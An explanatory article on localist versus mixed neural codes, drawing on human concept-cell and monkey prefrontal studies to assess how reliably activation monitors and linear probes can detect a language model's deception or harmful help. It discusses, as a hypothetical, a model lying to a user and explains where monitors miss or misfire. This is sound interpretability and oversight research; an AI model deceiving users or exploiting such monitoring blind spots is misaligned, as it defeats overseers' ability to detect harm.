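# Single-concept neurons and mixed codes: what each means for monitoring the internal reasoning of AI systems

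## What it means for a neuron to stand for one concept or for many

Brains and artificial neural networks both carry information in the activity of many simple units called neurons. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about what a single neuron stands for. In a localist code, one neuron stands for one concept, so someone who recorded only that neuron could tell whether the concept was present. Under mixed selectivity, one neuron responds to several variables, so its activity alone is usually ambiguous. Brains contain both kinds of neuron.

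The argument now matters in practice for AI safety. Whoever runs an artificial network can read every number inside it, so a developer could monitor a language model's internal activity for signs of deception, or of help with a weapon, and intervene before the model acts. Watching one unit is enough if such a concept has its own unit, but if the concept exists only as a pattern over thousands of units, the developer needs to read all of them and have a rule for combining their activity. Which of these holds in trained language models, and how does that affect the reliability of the monitoring?

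### Activity, populations and readouts

A biological neuron fires brief electrical pulses, and researchers usually describe its activity by its firing rate, the number of pulses per second. An artificial neuron's activity, or activation, is a number that the network computes. Recording N neurons at one moment gives N numbers, which you can treat as the coordinates of a point in activity space, which has one axis per neuron. Each situation puts the population at some point in this space. In a brain, repeating the same stimulus produces a cloud of points, because the firing is never quite the same twice.

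A linear readout is the simplest device that can use such a point. It multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Geometrically, this is a flat cut through activity space, a line for two neurons or a plane for three, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) count information as usable if a linear readout can extract it, because a single unit of a simple artificial network can perform that readout. They explain the need for such a test with the example of the retina, which already contains all the information for recognising an object, although only something as complicated as the visual system can extract it. AI researchers call the same device a linear probe and train it on labelled examples to detect one property from a layer's activations.

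### Grandmother cells and other codes

The best-known illustration of a localist code is the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only when a person recognises their grandmother. According to *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski was the first to propose such cells explicitly, in 1967, calling them "gnostic units". The popular name comes from a story Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon. According to Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, the surgeon treated Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, by removing the brain cells that held Portnoy's memory of his mother. Portnoy still understood what a mother was but had lost every association with his own, and the surgeon went on to study grandmother cells. Barwich dates the lecture to 1969, while Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the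 “grandmother cell”*, dates it to 1967.

Lettvin and Konorski both described many cells per concept, though people tend to remember the idea as one cell per grandmother. In Lettvin's story, as Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* retells it, the surgeon has to destroy several thousand neurons. Konorski, according to *Recognizing Sights, Smells, and Sounds with Gnostic Fields*, thought that a redundant set of gnostic neurons represents each category. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* points out that nobody has reported a patient who lost the ability to recognise one highly familiar object and nothing else, and counts this against the idea that grandmother cells have any causal role. If a single cell held each concept, injuries should occasionally erase just one concept. With thousands of copies they hardly ever would, so the objection is much weaker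 against what Konorski and Lettvin described.

In *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, Coltheart also distinguishes grandmother cells, which respond to one particular object, from gnostic units, which respond to every member of a category, such as all elderly ladies. Both count as local. Gnostic units are the useful kind for monitoring an AI system, because a unit that responds to lying in general makes a unit for one particular lie unnecessary.

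A sparse distributed code sits between localist and thoroughly mixed codes. Only a small share of the neurons is active for any one concept, but each neuron takes part in several concepts, so an observer has to see which neurons fire together to identify the concept. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the neurons in human patients that fire for a single celebrity are part of a sparse distributed code or a localist one. In a mixed code, most neurons respond to several variables, and information about each variable is spread over much of the population. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) describes a classic case from the arm area of the monkey's motor cortex, where each neuron responds to a broad range of arm movements. When researchers represented each neuron by an arrow, weighted the arrows by the neurons' activity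 and added them up, the total pointed very nearly in the direction the arm moved.

These codes are harder to tell apart by watching activity than their definitions suggest. Plaut and McClelland (2010) note that a localist unit often becomes active for things that merely resemble its own concept. In a model of word reading with one unit per word, the input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue". So even in a network built to be localist, an active unit is weak evidence that its concept is present, unless the observer knows how active the unit has to be.

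### Two yes-or-no variables

Miller and Fusi (2013) explain why a network would mix concepts within single neurons. In *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind*, they argue that a brain in which every neuron had its own job is possible but would not work very well. An example with just two yes-or-no variables shows why.

Suppose a user asks a language model whether a statement is true. Let A be 1 if the model internally represents the statement as true and 0 otherwise. Let B be 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The model is lying when exactly one of A and B is 1. Real models are messier than this, but an observer would like to detect when exactly one of them is 1.

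This example uses three sets of neurons. The pure pair is p₁ = A and p₂ = B. The adding pair is q₁ = A + B and q₂ = 1 + A − B. Both neurons in the adding pair sum the variables, but with different weights, and the second has a resting activity of 1, which B lowers. The third set is the pure pair plus a conjunction neuron, c = A × B, which is active only when both variables are.

| A | B | Pure pair (p₁, p₂) | Adding pair (q₁, q₂) | With conjunction neuron (p₁, p₂, c) | Exactly one? |
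|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | no |

A and B are trivial to read from the pure pair and nearly as easy to read from the adding pair. The sum q₁ + q₂ is 3 when A is true and 1 when A is false, so we can read A with a threshold of 2. The difference q₁ − q₂ is 1 or −1 depending on B, so we can read B with a threshold of 0. An observer who has both neurons therefore loses no information through this kind of mixing.

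A linear readout cannot compute "exactly one" from either pair. Suppose that weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t worked on the pure pair. The two "yes" rows require w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The two "no" rows require 0 ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. Because t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ would have to be both greater than t and at most t, which is a contradiction. The adding pair fails too, because its four points are the corners of the same square, enlarged and turned by 45 degrees. The "yes" corners are still diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. Computer scientists call this the exclusive-or, or XOR, problem. A linear readout can get at most three of the four rows right.

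Adding c solves the problem. The sum p₁ + p₂ − 2c is 0, 1, 1, 0 down the rows, so a threshold of ½ separates the 1s from the 0s, and A and B remain as readable as before. The extra neuron lifts one corner of the square out of its plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate any corners of a tetrahedron from the rest. Of the sixteen ways to label four points "yes" or "no", linear readouts can produce fourteen on the square and all sixteen on the tetrahedron.

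*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard terms. A neuron that reflects one variable, like p₁, has pure selectivity. A neuron whose activity is a weighted sum of several variables, like q₁, has linear mixed selectivity. If no weighted sum can describe a neuron's response, as with c, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The paper's example is a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, then finds one of the two fruits, and should eat it only if it matches the smell.

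Pure neurons fail on only two of the sixteen labellings, but the number of labellings that need extra dimensions grows exponentially with the number of points, and Tye and colleagues note that these become the majority. Fusi and colleagues calculate that when two variables have k values each, pure neurons can spread the k² resulting situations over at most 2k − 1 dimensions (counting one for the offset from the origin). With ten values each, pure neurons can cover at most 19 of a possible 100 dimensions.

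Mixing everything is impractical too. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, and a network would need about that many neurons to reach the maximum number of dimensions. The mixing neurons must also differ from one another, since a thousand copies of c add no more dimensions than one.

This argument applies only to linear readouts. A study of mouse navigation, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions*, points out that a nonlinear decoder could recover XOR from pure neurons. In the lying example, an observer could train one probe for what the model believes and another for what it asserts, then compare their outputs. The observer could also use q₁ alone by checking whether it equals 1, but this is the middle value, so a single threshold cannot isolate it.

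### Localist for which variable?

A conjunction neuron, which is active only when A and B are both true, is mixed with respect to A and B. The same neuron is perfectly localist with respect to the single variable "both are true". Whether a neuron counts as mixed or localist therefore depends on which variables are used to describe it.

A grandmother cell can be described as either a single-concept neuron or a mixed one, as Taylor and Xu (2024) point out in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*. A neuron that fires for the combination of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired", but for none of these alone, is a clear case of nonlinear mixed selectivity and also a localist neuron for Jennifer Aniston. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) make a similar observation in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational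 geometries*. A neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward looks mixed, but it can also be described by a single variable, the value of the action. They add that the choice of variables doesn't affect the dimensionality of the population, such as whether four points form a square or a tetrahedron.

Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, argue that the word "feature" is vague. A position seems to be one feature although it has two coordinates, whereas position plus context seems to be two. This matters less to someone building an alarm, who picks the variable ("the model is deceiving the user") and can ask whether any unit is localist for it. They also warn that a neuron that seems to respond to one thing may be a mixed neuron that nobody has tested on enough things, and this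 problem is harder for the builder to avoid. For example, a unit that picked out deception in every test prompt might also fire for crime fiction, if the tests had none.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token position. The model is a stack of layers, each of which reads from the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

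That nonlinear function determines how a neuron mixes its inputs. A simple version leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron that receives A + B then has activities 0, 1, 1, 2 down the rows of the table, which is linear mixing. Subtracting 1 from its input changes the activities to 0, 0, 0, 1, which is the conjunction neuron. Tye and colleagues describe the same change in biological neurons, where the firing threshold produces it, and note that mixing is almost unavoidable in artificial networks because every unit begins by summing many inputs.

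No comparable operation acts on each coordinate of the residual stream separately. Layers take weighted sums of the coordinates, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to stand for anything. Researchers look for directions, which are particular combinations of coordinates. A network can use more directions than it has coordinates if some of them overlap, which is known as superposition.

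### Recall and false positives

A monitor is a procedure that reads a model's internal activations while the model is in use and raises an alarm. Its recall is the share of harmful cases that trigger the alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the alarm threshold usually increases both.

A monitor's false positive rate has to be very low because most use is harmless. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 100 false alarms along with the 90 real ones, which a human team could check.

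The table gives a small model of how the code affects these numbers. Let A now mean that a request is harmful and B that it concerns chemistry, with all four rows equally common. A monitor that reads only p₁ makes no errors. A monitor that reads only q₁ makes errors wherever the alarm is set. With the alarm set at 1, it has full recall, but harmless chemistry requests also set it off, so its false positive rate is 50%. With the alarm set at 2, it has no false positives but misses half of the harmful requests. Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed neuron doesn't mean anything by itself. That is a little strong, since q₁ = 2 shows that a request is both harmful and about chemistry, but at q₁ = 1 an observer cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one about chemistry. A monitor that also reads q₂ can use the sum q₁ + q₂, which works as well as p₁.

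That assumes neurons without noise and an observer who has noticed the problem and knows the right weights. If only 1% of the harmless requests in the test set concerned chemistry, the monitor on q₁ alone, with its alarm set at 1, would have full recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It might then be mistaken for a monitor on a localist unit, but in a school's chemistry course it would go off at nearly every question.

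## Neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person or thing

Concept cells are the human brain's best candidates for a localist code. These neurons lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and that people need to form memories of events. A concept cell fires when someone sees almost any picture of a particular person, place or object, and often when they read or hear the name.

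### Electrodes and screening pictures

Researchers can record these cells only because of epilepsy surgery. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reports that drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of epilepsy patients. Surgeons may implant electrodes in these patients for a week or more to find where the seizures start. Each electrode can carry eight extra wires, 40 micrometres thick, that pick up the pulses of individual neurons. Surgeons choose where to place the electrodes on medical grounds alone, so researchers record whichever neurons are near the wires.

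One wire usually picks up pulses from several neurons, and software sorts the pulses by shape into "units". Each unit is either a single neuron or a small group that the software couldn't separate. In one 16-minute recording, a unit that responded to the Taj Mahal produced about 1% of the 17,439 pulses on its wire, and the researchers could see its response only after sorting the pulses.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed eight patients an average of 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. Within hours, they showed the patients three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had made a unit fire. Over 21 sessions they recorded 993 units, of which 132 responded to at least one picture. Each of these 132 responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on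 average. The researchers classed 51 of them as invariant, because their firing distinguished pictures of one particular person or thing from the rest better than it distinguished any of 99 random sets of pictures. Of the 51, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

The most famous unit fired to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and barely responded to other pictures, even those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A third responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the unit's response matched what the patient believed the pictures showed.

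Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both an individual and that individual's written name. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, a 2009 paper from Quian Quiroga's group, describes neurons that fired to a person's spoken name as well as to photographs and the written name. It reports that this invariance increases along the hierarchy of areas within the medial temporal lobe. Zimmer (2009) recounts in *The legend of grandmother cells continues* that some cells responded to the researchers, whom the patients had met only a day or two earlier.

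Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, measured the invariance more precisely by presenting each stimulus 30 times. Of 450 units, 35 were responsive. A unit that responded to one photograph of a person had a 0.78 probability of responding to another photograph of the same person. Across the 47 people or things that made units fire, the written name produced a response in 38% of cases and the spoken name in 45%. The responses were close to all-or-nothing. Smells can also activate such cells. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that fired in response to the picture, the written word and the smell of a banana.

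### Stories and sleep

A cell that fires in response to every photograph of an actor could still be mixed if its response depended on the situation. Hippocampal neurons in rodents and monkeys commonly change their firing with the surroundings or the task. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether human neurons do the same. For each session they chose two people or places and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan while visiting the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Nine patients learned and retold the stories 10 to 15 times.

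Of the 737 units, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other. Only one of those 33 fired differently in the two stories about that person or place, and none of the other 704 units distinguished between the stories. The researchers also built a decoder, a statistical rule that predicts the situation from the activity of all the units in a session. It identified the right person or place in 84% of trials but the right story in only 46%, where chance is 50%.

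The patients knew which story they were in, so their brains held that information somewhere. But a session yielded only about 35 units, so the decoder's failure is weak evidence that the hippocampus as a whole lacks it. The result for the 33 responsive units is firmer, because further tests showed that nearly all of their responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent. Both stories used the same photograph, which might have favoured a stable response, but when patients retold the stories from memory, none of the 22 units that the researchers could analyse distinguished them either. However, two earlier human studies reported neurons that responded to particular combinations, and other researchers have found mixed neurons in the human hippocampus during inference.

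In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units through the night in 17 patients. In the evening, each patient learned a story made from 6 to 12 pictures that had activated some of their neurons. In tests that evening and the next morning, 339 units responded to at least one picture. The researchers set aside 25 that responded to several. The remaining 314 seemed specific to one thing, but only 86 of them (27%) also responded to its written name.

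While patients recalled the story, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more before the pictures that activate them appeared on the screen. During slow-wave sleep, the hippocampal cells fired about twice a second, close to their waking rate, and cells for different parts of the story tended to fire together. This pattern was clearest during ripples, which are brief bursts of fast electrical waves in the hippocampus. During ripples, the correlation between two such cells' pulse counts was 0.18, compared with 0.04 for unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates, though the 0.18 comes from only 13 pairs.

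During slow-wave sleep, the neurons did not fire in the order of the story. Of the 28 hippocampal pairs with a clear firing order, 11 matched the order of the pictures, which is no better than chance. Rodent place cells, which fire at particular locations, do repeat the order of a route during sleep. Someone reading the sleeping patients' neurons could have learned which people and things belonged together, but not the order in which they appeared.

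### How many concepts activate one cell

A strict grandmother cell would respond to only one concept, but 8 of the 51 invariant units from 2005 responded to two different individuals or objects, and 7 of the 35 units from 2020 responded to more than one identity. The concepts are often related. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) reports that the Jennifer Aniston unit also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and that a Luke Skywalker unit also fired to Yoda. Cells can also start responding to new concepts during an experiment. Ison and colleagues edited pictures so that, for example, Aniston appeared beside the Eiffel Tower. After several viewings, a cell that had responded only to the person also responded to the tower.

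Each concept also activates many neurons. Rey and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a familiar concept activates about 0.2% of neurons. In a region of ten million neurons, that would be 20,000 cells, more than the several thousand in Lettvin's story. If every familiar concept activates 0.2% of the neurons, the average neuron responds to 0.2% of the familiar concepts. For someone who knows 10,000 people, places and things, that is 20 concepts per neuron.

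Screening with a hundred pictures would rarely reveal that a neuron responds to several concepts. Suppose that each neuron has an independent 0.2% chance of responding to any given concept. If researchers showed pictures of 100 different things, 82% of neurons would respond to none of them, 16% to exactly one and 2% to two or more. Nine in ten responsive neurons would look like single-concept cells, although each responded to about 20 concepts in all. The sleep study's criterion for its 314 selective units was even easier to meet, since the evening and morning sessions used at most twelve pictures. Real neurons surely vary more than this model allows, and a few may respond to only one concept, but counts from screening can't establish that. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued similarly in 2005 that if half an hour is enough to find a picture that activates a cell, the cell probably responds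 to other things as well.

*Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* (2015) reports a much broader code. During realistic viewing, 28% of hippocampal neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. That is nearly half of the neurons, whereas 14% of units in the 2005 study responded to anything, so the viewing conditions or the criteria must have made a large difference.

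Researchers also disagree about why some cells respond to several people. Cao (2025) describes "feature neurons" that respond to groups of similar-looking faces, whoever they belong to. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that this study showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold for counting a response, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the cells fired too late for visual processing. But Cao also found that the groupings predicted responses to new faces, which noise alone would not do. On either account, an active cell may not identify one person.

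### The localist case and the reply

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that the brain uses grandmother cells. He defined a localist neuron as one that codes for one familiar thing, doesn't directly help represent anything else, and has an output that can be interpreted without reference to other neurons (quoted in Roy (2013), *An extension of the localist representation theory*). Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, keeps only the last condition. In a model of word reading, a unit for one letter is active for every word that contains the letter, but it still stands for that letter. Roy therefore doesn't treat a neuron's response to several concepts as evidence that it isn't localist.

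Plaut and McClelland replied to Bowers in 2010. According to Roy, they argued that a cell is localist only if it responds to one class of stimuli and no other, which nobody can show with a hundred pictures. But they also observed that localist units become partly active for similar inputs, which gives Bowers a possible defence. The Aniston cell may stand for Aniston alone and respond to Kudrow only because the two inputs are similar.

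Spillover should be weaker than the response to the cell's own concept. In the 2020 paper, Rey and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that had activated the same cell. The two responses differed detectably in strength in 20% of pairs showing the same person and in 14% of pairs showing different people, so the second person's picture usually activated the cell about as strongly as the first's. Spillover therefore does not explain the strong responses, but it could explain some of the responses too weak to pass the threshold, which the comparison leaves out. For example, a cell for Oprah Winfrey fired less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg.

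Roy's letter analogy works only if the concepts a cell responds to share something, as words share a letter. For Aniston and Kudrow, it could be *Friends*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that fired to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They attribute this to an association the patient had learned, not to a category, yet the category "Rocky's opponents" would fit all three observations. People can find a label for almost any short list after the fact, so a label is convincing only once it predicts the cell's responses to things the patient has not yet seen in the experiment.

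Roy's most striking evidence is an experiment by Cerf and colleagues, in which patients saw two superimposed images and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the images according to the firing of four neurons, and patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. This shows that a few cells are enough to tell which of two known images someone is thinking about. A cell that also responded to 20 other things would have worked just as well, as long as the competing image was not one of them. Roy also says that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe have such explicit tuning. In the 2005 recordings, these cells made up 39% of the units that responded to something, but 5% of all units.

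The recordings best fit a sparse distributed code. They don't fit Bowers's strict definition, and in a thoroughly distributed code each neuron would respond to many pictures, whereas these neurons responded to about 3%.

### Reading one cell, or ten

Suppose an observer records from one neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston. If the neuron doesn't fire, that is only weak evidence that the patient isn't thinking of her. By the 2020 estimates, a second photograph of her activates about 80% of the neurons that responded to the first, and her written name activates about 40%, so the observer would miss about one photograph in five and most written names.

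A cell's activity is also ambiguous. A cell that responds to one person has about a 4% chance of responding to any given close associate, such as Hillary Clinton for a Bill Clinton cell, and less than a 1% chance of responding to someone unrelated. Across thousands of concepts, even these small chances could add up to many that activate the cell. If the Aniston cell responds to 20 things and she comes to mind no more often than the others, she accounts for one in twenty of its responses. The strength of the firing would do little to identify those responses. In the 2005 test, the cell's firing separated Aniston perfectly from everything else, but only among 87 pictures.

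Reading several Aniston cells together makes both kinds of error rarer, because the other concepts they respond to mostly differ from cell to cell. The table compares reading one cell with requiring at least three of ten to fire, assuming the cells respond independently.

| What the patient sees | One cell | At least three of ten cells |
|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of Aniston | 80% | over 99% |
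| Aniston's written name | 40% | 83% |
| A close associate | 4% | 0.6% |
| An unrelated person | under 1% | under 0.02% |

Real cells for associated people probably overlap in clumps, so the advantage would be smaller in practice.

Even with ten cells, there is much the observer couldn't tell. Concept cells fire both for people the patient sees and for people they only remember. Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017) found in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* that the cells also fire, more weakly and later, for pictures that patients don't report seeing. If context doesn't affect the cells, their firing shows whom a thought is about but not what the thought is. A monitor with that limitation could detect that a conversation was about a weapon, but not whether the user wanted to build it or ban it.

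A population of neurons can reveal a concept even when no single recorded neuron responds selectively to it. In *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in ten patients who were watching an episode of the television series *24*. For each patient, they trained a neural network to recognise concepts such as the White House from the pulses on all the wires. When the patients later recounted the episode, the network's output for a concept tended to rise in the four seconds before they named it. Only 37 of 626 units responded selectively to a single character, and the network did no worse on concepts that had no such unit. Logistic regression, a linear readout, did not beat chance on the same task.

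## Monkey prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus: mixed neurons that a linear readout can use

Concept cells are unusually easy to interpret. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that monkeys and humans need for planning and following rules, instead respond to several aspects of a task at once. Fusi and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three.

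### Remembering two objects

The best-known evidence that this mixing is useful comes from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In the recognition version, the monkey then saw another sequence and reported whether it was the same. In the recall version, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. Four objects make 12 ordered pairs, so the two versions gave 24 conditions.

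The researchers tested whether the population carried information about a variable even when no single neuron did. They altered the data so that each neuron's average activity was the same in both versions of the task. A decoder could still tell the two versions apart, and its accuracy rose with the number of neurons. The same test gave the same result for the objects' identities.

The lying example shows how this is possible if we pair p₂, which equals B, with a neuron d that is active when exactly one of A and B is 1. Each is active in half of the cases where A is 1 and half of the cases where A is 0, so neither alone gives any information about A. Together they determine A, which equals d when p₂ is 0 and the opposite of d when p₂ is 1. A developer who searched a language model for neurons whose average activity differed between true and false statements would discard both.

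A single linear readout can't fully use this kind of information. If every neuron has the same average activity in both versions of the task, every weighted sum of neurons also has the same average in both. A decoder needs at least two steps, such as reading B first and then using it to interpret d.

### Why each extra dimension doubles the options

Rigotti and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the activity filled. With 24 conditions, the maximum is 24, counting one for the offset from the origin. Pure neurons could fill at most eight: one for the offset, one for the version of the task, and three each for the first and second objects. (Four neurons, one per object, add only three dimensions because exactly one is active at a time, so any three determine the fourth.) Linear mixing would not raise the limit of eight.

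Dimensionality matters because the number of ways a linear readout can classify the conditions grows exponentially with it. In d dimensions, a readout has d adjustable numbers, which are its weights and its threshold. They can be set to produce any combination of yes-or-no answers for some set of d conditions, and there are 2ᵈ such combinations. Adding a dimension increases the size of that set by one condition, which doubles the number of combinations.

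For 24 dimensions this gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, which is every possible way to label the 24 conditions "yes" or "no". For eight dimensions it gives only 256. The true number for eight dimensions is higher, since the readout also has some influence over the other 16 conditions. But a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 puts the ceiling at 781,312, which is less than 5% of all the labellings. (For the four corners of a square, which fill three dimensions, the same formula gives the fourteen labellings counted earlier.)

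The researchers used this relationship to infer the dimensionality from an estimate of how many labellings a linear readout could perform reliably. Counting dimensions directly would have given too high a number, because random variation in firing scatters the measured averages in every available direction.

The 237 recorded neurons were too few for this, so the researchers made extra ones by swapping the object labels in the recordings. For example, they could relabel a neuron that fired for a cup followed by a flower as one that fired for a flower followed by a key. As they added these neurons, the estimated dimensionality approached the maximum of 24.

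This resampling step assumes that, for each recorded neuron, the brain contains others that respond in the same way but to different objects. That is plausible because the task did not favour any object, but it makes the figure of 24 an extrapolation from the recordings. The step could not have produced the nonlinear mixing, though. A neuron that only adds contributions from the task version, the first object and the second object still does so after the researchers swap the object labels. A population of such neurons would have stayed at eight dimensions however many relabelled copies they added.

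### What happens when animals make mistakes

The dimensionality fell when the monkeys made errors in the recall version. A decoder could still identify the objects from the activity on those trials, so the monkeys seem to have remembered them. The mixing had weakened mainly in its nonlinear part.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to turn left or right according to the exclusive-or of two cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the combination of cues on error trials than on correct ones. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, which makes it less likely that they had stopped paying attention on error trials.

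*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found no such drop. Two monkeys saw a white square, waited three seconds and saw a second square. They had to keep their gaze still if the second square was in the same place as the first, and look at the second square if it wasn't. The researchers counted a neuron as nonlinearly mixed if its response to a square's location depended on whether the square came first or second. In the prefrontal cortex, their measure of this interaction averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials.

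These results may be compatible. The mice needed the combination that the researchers measured, because it gave the direction of the reward. Dang's monkeys needed to compare the locations of the two squares, but the researchers measured how location combined with order. A neuron could lose information about the comparison without any change in that measure. Dang and colleagues also note that they had few error trials and little nonlinear mixing to begin with, so they could have missed a decline.

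### Nonlinear mixing is often rare

The main purpose of Dang's study was to compare the prefrontal cortex with the posterior parietal cortex, a region further back that is active in many of the same tasks. Nonlinear mixing appeared in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%). The difference remained in samples with equal shares of neurons responding to location or order alone.

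However, their statistical test would classify about 5% of neurons as nonlinearly mixed by chance, or about 20 of the prefrontal neurons and 33 of the parietal ones. The observed parietal count is therefore what one would expect if none of these neurons mixed location and order nonlinearly, and the prefrontal count exceeds chance by only about 15 neurons. Many neurons with weak nonlinear mixing could have failed the test, which used as few as six trials per location, but the result is far from what one would expect if strong nonlinear mixing were widespread in the cortex.

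The count also depended on which variables were tested. The researchers found nonlinear mixing of location and task period (the first square versus the delay after it) in 11.5% of prefrontal and 5.7% of parietal neurons. Nonlinear mixing of location and reward was near chance in both regions. Prefrontal mixing increased during a session as the monkeys learned which location was special that day.

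Some prefrontal neurons show no obvious mixing. Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, recorded 691 neurons while two monkeys judged whether two displays contained the same number of dots. Of the 117 neurons whose activity reflected the decision ("same" or "different"), 68 (58%) reflected neither number. Only 34% of the neurons that responded to the first number were similarly selective, and the share was the same for the second number.

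The pure decision neurons could still be mixed in a different task, as Vaccari and colleagues would caution. The monkeys also did not yet know which movement they would have to make, so the experiment gave these neurons little chance to mix the decision with an action. Even so, the recordings don't support a rule that prefrontal neurons mix everything. The recordings cover only two regions of the cortex, while a later survey of mouse cortex covered 43.

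### When mixing costs accuracy

High dimensionality helps an observer classify combinations, but sometimes the observer wants to identify the separate components. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (Orhan and Ma, 2014) analysed how much mixing reduces accuracy in that case. The paper focused on vision, where natural scenes contain several objects at once. In a high-level visual area of the monkey brain, many neurons respond to a pair of objects with roughly the average of their responses to each object alone.

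A simplified version with two neurons shows why averaging is a problem. Suppose that two quantities, s₁ and s₂, drive two neurons:

x = w·s₁ + (1 − w)·s₂

y = (1 − w)·s₁ + w·s₂

Each neuron also has independent noise with variance 1. At w = 1 the neurons are pure, and at w = ½ they are identical. An observer who knows w can recover s₁ as (w·x − (1 − w)·y) / (2w − 1), since the contributions of s₂ cancel. But dividing by 2w − 1 also magnifies the noise, especially when the neurons are similar and 2w − 1 is small.

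| Weight w on a neuron's main input | Variance of the estimate of s₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 13 |
| 0.5 | no estimate possible |

The sum of the two quantities is still easy to read, because x + y equals s₁ + s₂ for any w. The observer loses information only about how much each quantity contributed.

Orhan and Ma found that, in more realistic models, this kind of averaging usually reduces accuracy more than even a large drop in the neurons' response strength or a large increase in their noise. The loss grows with the number of objects. They suggest that attending to one object helps mainly because it reduces the mixing. Another common form of mixing, in which one stimulus divides the response to the other, reduces accuracy much less.

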